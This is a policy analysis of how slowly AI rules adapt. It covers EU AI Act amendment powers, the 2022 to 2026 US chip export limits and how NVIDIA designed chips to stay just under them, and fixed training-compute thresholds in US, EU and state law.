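Legislators narrowed one category. Many AI features inside products, such as those that only improve convenience or efficiency, no longer count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety. They also moved machinery to its own sectoral rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said that Brussels had mostly given itself more time.

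Other parts of the 2021 scheme have lasted. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Omnibus added to them without removing any. The high-risk areas are still recognisable, because employers still hire people and schools still mark exams. But it is hard to judge how long these areas will last before the duties apply, and general-purpose models complicate even them. An employer who sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants may take on the legal duties of a high-risk system's developer, because nobody earlier in the supply chain intended that use.

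### The Commission's power to amend the lists

The Act lets the Commission change Annex III itself through a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three (European Commission, *Article 97*). The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can revoke it at any time.

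The Commission can add a use to Annex III only if the use falls in an area the annex already names, such as education, employment or law enforcement, and is at least as risky as the uses already listed (Future of Life Institute, *Article 7*). Annex III covers the pricing of life and health insurance, so the Commission could in principle add car insurance pricing if it found the risk equivalent. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that overall protection does not fall.

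This power would not have helped with either failure, because neither a general-purpose model nor nudification is a use in one of the named areas. The delegated powers do not cover the list of banned practices, so adding a ban always requires new legislation. The Commission must consider every year whether either list needs changing, and it published its first assessment in 2026, but it can only recommend new areas or changes to the bans.

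The Omnibus may also have delayed the Article 7 power. Article 7 is in the part of the Act that legislators postponed, and the Future of Life Institute gives 2 December 2027 as the date it starts to apply for Annex III. Article 97 appears to conflict with that date, since it confers the power from August 2024. But legislators exempted one neighbouring provision, on guidelines for classifying systems, from the postponement and did not exempt Article 7, which suggests the later date. If that date is right, the fast procedure will be unavailable for more than three of its first five years.

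### Legal certainty

Some of this slowness is deliberate. The Commission listed legal certainty among the aims of its 2021 proposal because companies invest more readily when they know which rules will apply. A medical device maker may spend years designing a product and getting it assessed. If the Commission could move that product into another tier at short notice, the firms that had prepared earliest would lose the most. Parliament gave "predictability and legal certainty" as its reason for requesting fixed new dates for the high-risk rules, in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. There is also a democratic argument that elected legislators are better placed than officials to decide on a ban, because it restricts what people may do.

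Critics of slow change can reply that a stable text gives little certainty once it no longer fits the technology. Between November 2021 and June 2023, one official draft exempted developers of general-purpose models, another put them under some of the high-risk rules and a third gave them a new set of duties. Even though the high-risk categories hardly changed, companies were also uncertain about when the rules would apply. Those that had prepared for August 2026 learned only that summer that the final law would give them until December 2027.

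The reply is a stronger argument against delay in filling a gap, where companies have no settled rule to rely on, than against caution in changing duties they already follow. The EU can also give notice without leaving a gap open for years, as it did with the ban on nudification. Companies had just over four months between the ban's entry into force and its application, which was enough time to add a filter or withdraw an app but would be far too little to redesign and reassess a medical device.

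## Chip performance limits in US export controls, 2022 to 2026

US export controls can change much faster than EU law. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs them, can put a rule into force within days and collect comments afterwards. It has limited sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. NVIDIA, the main seller, responded to the first two sets of limits by designing chips that stayed just under them.

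### The two-part test of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, released on 7 October 2022, aimed to keep China from using advanced chips for weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. Exporters needed a licence to send China any chip that met two conditions, and the Bureau would normally refuse the licence.

The first condition concerned processing speed. The Bureau multiplied the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip met the condition if the result was 4,800 or more. Many AI chips handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so they get the same score at either length. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800.

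The second condition was a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) between the chip and other chips, in both directions combined. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the processors idle. By requiring both conditions, the Bureau targeted chips suited to large clusters and did not restrict fast gaming cards that lack such links.

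The limits almost exactly matched the specifications of one product, NVIDIA's A100. NVIDIA's data sheet lists its speed as 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, 4 per cent over the performance limit. Its link speed was 600 GB/s, exactly at the link-speed limit.

### The A800 and the H800

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so NVIDIA needed to lower only one number. By early November 2022 it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's processing score of 4,992 but a link speed of 400 GB/s. NVIDIA said in a statement carried by The Express Tribune that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. Reprogramming mattered because the rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher transfer rate.

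NVIDIA had a head start because the government had told it by letter in late August to seek licences for the A100, its successor the H100, and future chips that matched the A100 on both measures. The company also had a strong incentive, with about $400 million of quarterly sales in China at stake, according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*.

NVIDIA made the same change to the H100, which scores about 15,800 for processing, more than three times the limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the H100's link speed as 900 GB/s. NVIDIA cut it to 400 GB/s and sold the modified chip as the H800. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the H800 by March 2023, according to Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. A Chinese company could therefore legally buy a chip with three times the processing speed of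 the one the Bureau had set out to block.

The two-part limit lasted about one month, counted from the rule's release to the first reports of the A800. The Bureau announced a replacement eleven months after those reports. The limit could fail without any advance in AI because the regulated company knew the number and could change its product. Even a well-chosen limit might have failed just as quickly if the measured feature was easy to reduce. The Bureau seems to have been unsure of its choice from the start, since it asked in the 2022 rule for comments on whether a broader or different scope was needed.

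### Processing performance and density

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau dropped link speed from the test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this was the measure around which NVIDIA had designed its chips for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that chips outside the first rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new test used two formulas:

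- **Total processing performance** = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length
- **Performance density** = total processing performance ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each step as two operations. The A800 scores 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as the A100. The applicable die area is the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's processing silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors.

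The strictest controls covered data-centre chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, whatever their link speed, and those with at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The Bureau added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a designer split an A100, which has a die of 826 square millimetres, into three equal chips, each would score only 1,664 but still have a density of about 6.0, so exporters would need a licence for it.

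A second tier covered somewhat weaker data-centre chips. These scored from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or at least 1,600 with a density between 3.2 and 5.92. Exporters could send these to China if they notified the Bureau and it did not object within 25 days. The Bureau also extended the licence requirement to many other countries, and to foreign offices of companies headquartered in China.

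### The H20 and the shift to running models

The new rule took general effect on 17 November 2023. Analysts had described NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, about a week earlier. Its total processing performance is 2,368, just over 1 per cent below the 2,400 limit. Its die is about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. The H20 therefore fell outside both tiers.

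| Chip | Total processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | yes | yes |
| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | no | yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | yes | yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | no | yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | no | no |

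For training, the H20 was a much poorer substitute than the H800 had been. A developer would need between six and seven H20s to match the processing speed of one H100. But the H20 had more memory bandwidth than the H100, so it could move data faster between its processor and its working memory. The 2022 rule had explicitly excluded transfers to this kind of memory from its link-speed count, and neither of the 2023 formulas includes memory.

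Memory bandwidth matters most when a language model is generating text, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each token (a word or part of a word). For a model with 70 billion one-byte weights answering a single user, reading those 70 gigabytes takes about 17.5 milliseconds on an H20 and 21 on an H100. The arithmetic for each token takes less than half a millisecond on either chip, so the H100's far faster processor is idle most of the time, and the H20 generates text about a fifth faster.

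When a company serves many users, its chips can read the weights once for a whole batch of requests, which makes fuller use of the faster processor. Long answers reduce this advantage because the chip must also store and reread a growing record of each conversation. A model processes a prompt faster than it writes an answer because it can handle many prompt tokens at once. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) cites speeds for H800 chips running models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Each chip read about 4,000 new prompt tokens a second but wrote 1,850.

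This became more important after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Other developers followed with similar models, which they trained by having them attempt problems many times and rewarding the successful attempts, so training also came to involve generating a lot of text. The H20 became more valuable for frontier AI, although neither the chip nor the rule had changed.

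The 2023 limits went out of date after about eleven months, if September 2024 is taken as the end point. That date is a judgement, because the limits still restricted chips for conventional training. In December 2024 the Bureau restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory as a separate component but exempted memory already packaged with a processor, as in the H20.

### Licence decisions and reversals in 2025 and 2026

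The government closed the H20 gap without rewriting the general formula. On 9 April 2025, about seven months after the release of o1-preview, it told NVIDIA that the company needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip matching its memory bandwidth or link speed. NVIDIA took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock it could no longer sell.

The restriction lasted about three months. In July NVIDIA said the US government had assured it that licences would be granted, and in August officials began granting them under an arrangement that would give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the H200, a stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 per cent share.

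The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but the Bureau now considers applications individually for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies, with a total processing performance of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4,800 GB/s. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that exporters must certify that there is enough supply for American customers, have the chips tested in the United States and guard against misuse through remote access.

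The Bureau added a memory limit but set it high enough to allow a chip with more memory bandwidth than the H20 and almost seven times its processing performance. Nothing in the intervening nine months had shown that such chips were less useful for military AI. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Chinese chipmakers of customers. This argument reflects a different view of the national interest, so the change is better described as a relaxation than as an update to an outdated limit.

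### Renting chips outside China

All these limits applied to shipments of chips, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre abroad and use them over the internet. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau cited credible reports of Chinese companies using foreign data centres and asked cloud providers what further regulations might help.

Some companies could also buy chips through foreign subsidiaries. The 2023 rule had covered these purchases, but the Bureau's later decisions caused confusion. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Quartz (2026) reported questions over whether Chinese companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had used the resulting gap to acquire NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips without licences. In guidance issued on 31 May, the Bureau of Industry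 and Security (2026) confirmed that the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies predated the abandoned rule and still applied.

Renting chips through the cloud remained possible for longer. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that China could "access our tech through the cloud" (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The House passed his bill to close the gap, but the Bureau of Industry and Security acted before the Senate did. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, 37 months after the Bureau had publicly acknowledged the problem.

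According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is a combined total processing performance of 12,000,000, at one data centre or across linked ones. That equals about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s.

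The rule also applies if someone changes the use of the chips after the original sale. Data centres already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though many American-owned buyers are exempt.

Companies can plan around the new limit because, like the earlier ones, it is a published number. Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to check whether the Bureau would count them together, and to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers. A Chinese developer might also rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres. This would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips need to exchange results constantly, but much easier for running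 a finished model, since each site can hold its own copy and serve different users. The rule is too new for anyone to know whether this will happen.

### The cost to Chinese developers

The argument that the limits failed is based mainly on NVIDIA's A800 and H800 chips. The company found a legal substitute within weeks, large Chinese companies bought it, and the Bureau concluded that the substitutes were nearly as good for training. Chinese developers then had most of another year to buy them.

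But data exchanges between the chips still take more than twice as long, because the links run at 400 GB/s instead of 900. When the A800 appeared, Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, called it a significant downgrade for data centres using thousands of chips. DeepSeek's engineers describe the slower links as a challenge in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). During training, they avoided splitting individual layers of the model across chips, which requires constant exchanges, and scheduled other exchanges to run while the processors were busy. They also fitted each eight-chip machine with eight fast network cards.

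These solutions took skilled labour and extra equipment, and smaller developers may have struggled to match them. But DeepSeek published its methods, so other companies could copy them without repeating all the work. The link-speed limit probably hindered the first developers to deal with it more than those that followed.

The 2023 limits were harder to get around in training because they measured processing speed directly. NVIDIA had to cut the processing performance of the best chip it could sell to China without restriction by 85 per cent, from about 15,800 to 2,368, and developers cannot recover that much by rearranging their software. The total delay to Chinese AI is still unknown because smuggled chips, earlier purchases and rented computing power all reduced the effect. The same limits still left Chinese buyers with a chip that could outperform the H100 at some tasks that involve running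 models at length.

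## Training-compute thresholds in law, 2023 to 2026

Lawmakers in Washington, Brussels, California and New York have attached duties to AI models trained with more than a fixed number of calculations, measured in FLOP. The thresholds are 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP for general models and, in one case, 10^23 for biology models. President Trump revoked one of these rules in January 2025, but nobody has raised or lowered any of the thresholds. In the 14 months after EU negotiators settled on theirs, the compute used in the largest known training run grew about ninefold.

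### Where the numbers came from

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to hand over the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of DNA and proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. These models were much smaller than chatbots, but officials worried that they might help someone design a pathogen. The Commerce Department was supposed to replace both thresholds with its own definition and keep it current, but it had not finished when the order was revoked on 20 January 2025.

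The order did not explain the figures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, the largest known model at the time. The general threshold was about five times that amount, so it exempted every existing model, though the next generation might well cross it.

When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, four models had already reached it: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2, and Gemini Ultra, which Google had announced that week and which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10^25. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study prepared for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) infer that the negotiators wanted to capture models at least as capable as the best then available. A developer whose model is over the threshold can try to persuade the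 Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

California adopted the American figure. Its first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, a new state agency would have set the compute figure from 2027. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. On 29 September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which kept 10^26 and dropped the cost test. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

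SB 53 is harder to update than the bill it replaced. The legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier draft would have let the Attorney General revise one of its main definitions. Under the final version, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes each year, but only the legislature can make them. In the findings reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need a new law.

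New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill also used a threshold of 10^26 but added a cost test, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes. Governor Hochul signed it that December, subject to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

The table gives each threshold's headroom, which is the threshold divided by the compute used in the largest relevant training run known at the time. A value below 1 means at least one model was already above the threshold.

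| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Adopted | Largest relevant model | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, general models | 10^26 | October 2023 | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.8 |
| US order, biology models | 10^23 | October 2023 | xTrimoPGLM, 6 × 10^23 | 0.17 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | December 2023 | Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | 0.2 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | September 2025 | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 | 0.22 |

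### The biology line on the day of signing

At least one biology model was over its line when Biden signed the order. Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can check this with a rule of thumb that Erben and colleagues recommend to regulators:

**Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, this rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

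In July 2023 the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University described xTrimoPGLM, a protein model with 100 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the threshold that the American order set nearly four months later. Its developers were in China and did not have to report it to the US government. The first American model to exceed the threshold by a wide margin was ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, which the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024.

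A reporting threshold is meant to capture some models, so a model above it does not show that the threshold is wrong. But officials who set a threshold below the existing frontier have no time beforehand to decide what to do with the reports. Seven months after ESM3's release, the order was no longer in force, and none of the three surviving laws has a separate threshold for biology. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none, so a general threshold at that level would not cover them either.

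### Counting the crossings

GPT-4 was the first model known to have passed 10^25, in March 2023. xAI's Grok-3 was the first known to have passed 10^26, in February 2025, four weeks after President Trump revoked the American order. No publicly known model crossed the order's general threshold while it was in force, so nobody can say how long the threshold would have stayed useful. The reporting duty may still have applied to Grok-3 for a while, because the order covered models in training and xAI probably did much of the training before the revocation.

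By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP. Its latest published list has 33, from twelve developers that include Aramco, the Saudi oil company, and France's Mistral as well as the famous laboratories. The list includes no models released after the middle of 2025, so the true number at the end of 2026 must be higher. Epoch AI identified another 22 models that were probably below the threshold but might not be.

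Most of these figures are rough. Epoch AI describes only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. Where a developer has published too little to calculate from, Epoch AI often infers a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known totals, the average error was a factor of 2.2. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which put the model above the EU's threshold when it was actually below it.

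Regulators therefore depend on what developers tell them. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring two calculations of each model's training compute. The first uses the model's parameters and data, and the second uses the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed achieved, which is usually between 20 and 60 per cent. When analysts have done both for the same model, the results have differed by at most a factor of two. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 three campaign groups and their co-signatories urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' declarations, including those on compute.

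### A forecast to the end of 2028

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecasts how many models these laws will cover if their thresholds stay the same. It estimates how much computing power the whole industry will have, then divides that total among models.

Kumar and Manning started with two estimates of how fast the computing power used for AI was growing, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year. They gave the lower estimate three times the weight, which produced a growth rate of about 4.1-fold. They assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of this computing power to train published models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. In data from 2017 to 2023, roughly 90 per cent of training compute consistently went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, and about 9 per cent to those in the next factor of ten down. Kumar and Manning drew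 models at random from each size group until they had used up its share, and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

The number of developers who can train models at the largest scale depends on how much of a year's training compute one run takes. At most two can if a run takes half, and at most twenty if it takes a twentieth. The simulation let this share vary between about 5 and 50 per cent.

| By the end of | Models over 10^25, median (90% interval) | Models over 10^26, median (90% interval) |
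|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The number of models above 10^25 has so far matched the forecast. Epoch AI counted 24 at the end of 2024, against a forecast of 23, though this was an easy test because Kumar and Manning had fixed that year's largest model at its known size. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 33, already within the range forecast for the end of that year. The count above 10^26 looks a little behind the forecast. The list gives figures above that level for only two models, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though it gives no figure for eight others. The list stops too early to test the forecasts for the end of 2025 or 2026.

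Kumar and Manning also ran their model on the years 2020 to 2023, and every real count fell inside the predicted interval. They had fitted the model to data from those same years, so this is weaker support than a test on new data would be. Erben and colleagues were much less certain about the near future. Their projections for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models over 10^25 FLOP.

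These counts do not correspond directly to the companies with legal duties. Some Chinese models are not sold in Europe, and a video generator may not count as general-purpose under the AI Act. A company that substantially modifies somebody else's model can also become responsible for it. The median forecast is that 24 models will exceed California's threshold of 10^26 by the end of 2026, as many as had exceeded the EU's threshold two years earlier.

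### How compute came apart from capability

When EU negotiators chose their compute threshold, 90 to 99 per cent of training compute went to pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. More compute meant a larger model trained on more text, and so a more capable one. The relation between compute and capability was never exact, and it shifted steadily because better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. It became much looser from September 2024.

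DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token, so the rule of thumb for training compute has to use the smaller figure. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a third of the EU threshold and less than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek reported that V3 matched GPT-4o on many benchmarks.

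A month later DeepSeek published R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length before answering. It performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model, on mathematics and coding tests. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of R1's compute went into the later stages of training, which brings the total to roughly 4 × 10^24. That put R1, one of the most capable models in the world, well below the EU line, while Aramco's Metabrain, at 1.1 × 10^25, was above it.

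Reasoning training gives unusually large gains for the compute it uses. Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind illustrate this with R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from about 10 per cent to 71 per cent over 8,000 steps of reasoning training, which took about a fifth as much compute as the first phase of its training. They also compare GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built on it. The score on a set of hard science questions rose from 48 to 77 per cent, and the added training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's original compute. Some of that improvement came from letting o1 think for longer. If OpenAI had used the same compute to continue the first phase of training, the scores would barely have moved.

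GPT-5, released in August 2025, reversed the usual pattern of newer models using more training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months before, although GPT-5 was better at tasks such as coding and search. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, new reasoning techniques let a developer cut compute for the first phase of training about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million for the first phase and $2 million for the rest of training needs only $20 million for the first phase and the same $2 million for the rest.

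OpenAI could in theory have applied the same techniques to a model the size of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the spare compute for experiments and enough suitable training problems, and was under pressure from competitors to release something. Epoch AI expected the dip in total training compute to be temporary. Compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, from a very small base, and once it makes up most of the total, further growth raises the total too.

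California legislators adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations just after GPT-5's release in summer 2025. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. If that estimate is right and GPT-5 used no more compute than GPT-4.5, GPT-5 fell below the state's definition of a frontier model. The estimate may be too low, because a later article puts GPT-4.5's training cost close to Grok 4's, at around $500 million. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether GPT-5, the best-known new model of that summer, met the definition.

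Other methods, such as distillation, also leave compute out of the total. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher", and regulators usually count only the student's training. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute. Meta used distillation to train its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one. New York's original bill had a clause for distilled models, which is sensible, but regulators would need to know which teacher a developer used.

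Developers also train models on text that other models have written. The AI Act lists generating such text among the activities to be counted, but Biden's order did not, and Erben and colleagues' own counting rules would mostly leave it out. For a model made by merging several others, they recommend counting only the largest component, since merging mostly reuses existing abilities. Ten merged models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26. They admit that a developer could use merging to hide compute, but found no evidence that anyone was doing so.

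After training, a model's abilities still depend on how its operator runs it. With a search engine, a programming environment and more computing time per problem, a model can solve problems that it otherwise fails, while its training compute stays the same. A company could therefore test a model, find it harmless, and make it considerably more capable six months later without adding to the compute that the law counts.

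### A threshold that should both fall and rise

Suppose lawmakers want a threshold to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, and that training such a model took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If the compute needed halves every nine months, the threshold has to fall about 2.5-fold a year. If lawmakers instead want to cover only the most advanced models of the day, because those might have abilities nobody has seen before, the threshold has to rise as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs, which has grown four- to fivefold a year. The table uses 4.5-fold.

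| Date | To catch a fixed ability | To catch the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 1 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 |
| December 2024 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| December 2025 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| December 2026 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 9.1 × 10^26 |

After three years, the threshold that tracks a fixed level of ability and the one that tracks the frontier are almost 1,500-fold apart. The EU's unchanged threshold of 10^25 FLOP is sixteen times too high for the fixed ability and about ninety times too low for the frontier.

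The falling threshold would reach 3.1 × 10^23 in September 2027, about as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 has none of the abilities that worried legislators in 2023, because OpenAI trained it with the methods of 2020. The law would need to consider when a model was trained, as well as how much compute it took, to avoid regulating GPT-3 and dozens of other old models. By the end of 2023, 54 notable models were already above 10^23. The schedule is also only an average, so the threshold would still miss some models. In December 2024 it would have been 4.0 × 10^24, and DeepSeek-V3 used only 3.3 × 10^24.

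Raising the threshold exempts models with known dangers, even if the increase is a more modest one, to 10^26 FLOP. With the same nine-month doubling time, a developer in December 2026 can get sixteen times as much out of each operation as in 2023. A model just under the new threshold could then be as capable as one trained with 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 2023, which is 160 times the amount that EU negotiators had considered worrying. Moving the threshold accounts for a factor of 10, and better methods account for a factor of 16.

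That may be acceptable if society has adapted in the meantime. Erben and colleagues argue that a model can become less risky over time because people have built defences against it or other AI systems help to protect them. This is plausible for phishing or fake news, where filters can improve. It is less plausible for help with biological weapons, since vaccines and disease surveillance take years to build and a novice needs to succeed only once.

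EU law does not settle whether the threshold is meant to track the most advanced models or to identify risky ones. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which suggests the threshold should rise as models improve. But the duties exist because of systemic risk, and a model doesn't become less risky when somebody trains a larger one. The article on updates, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, gives two example reasons to change the threshold. One is algorithmic improvement, which reduces the compute needed for a given ability and is a reason to lower the threshold. The other is more efficient hardware, which makes large training runs more common and is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to follow the frontier.

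Erben and colleagues chose the frontier. They recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and dealing with the spread of older abilities through other rules. Their reasons are largely practical. A regulator can examine only so many models, and estimating how fast algorithms improve at the largest scale would require experiments that are too expensive to run. (A threshold tied to the largest training run would rise by itself, but it has problems of its own.)

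### The EU's review of its own number

The EU threshold was still 10^25 in November 2026, according to the Commission's online version of the Act, which includes the July 2026 amendments. The Commission can change it without new legislation. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and Parliament and the Council can only object.

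Complaints about the threshold began before the rules applied. In February 2025, a month after R1 appeared, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) reported that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining it. By July, France and Germany were pressing the Commission to raise the threshold so that local firms would have fewer duties, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI, also supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September.

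In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre published six outside studies it had commissioned to help apply the rules. The studies do not bind the Commission. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, arguing that 10^25 would capture too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk. With six months between reviews, they advised setting the threshold high enough to allow for a doubling of the largest training runs. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed identifying high-impact models by benchmark scores instead, with an update every six months and precautions against companies deliberately underperforming on the benchmarks. A third study, summarised in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, suggested measuring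 how widely people use a model, though this could bring more companies under the rules.

The recommended threshold of 10^26 would have put 23 of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list below the threshold, including both of Mistral's and the original GPT-4. Even if all eight models without an estimate were above it, only ten would have remained, the bottom of the range that Erben and colleagues were aiming for. Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 fits that aim better. The threshold would probably have needed raising again in 2027.

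LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from early February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but lowered the priority of work on other criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by 9 April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had asked for one and tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months. The July 2026 amendment did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August with the 2023 threshold still in place.

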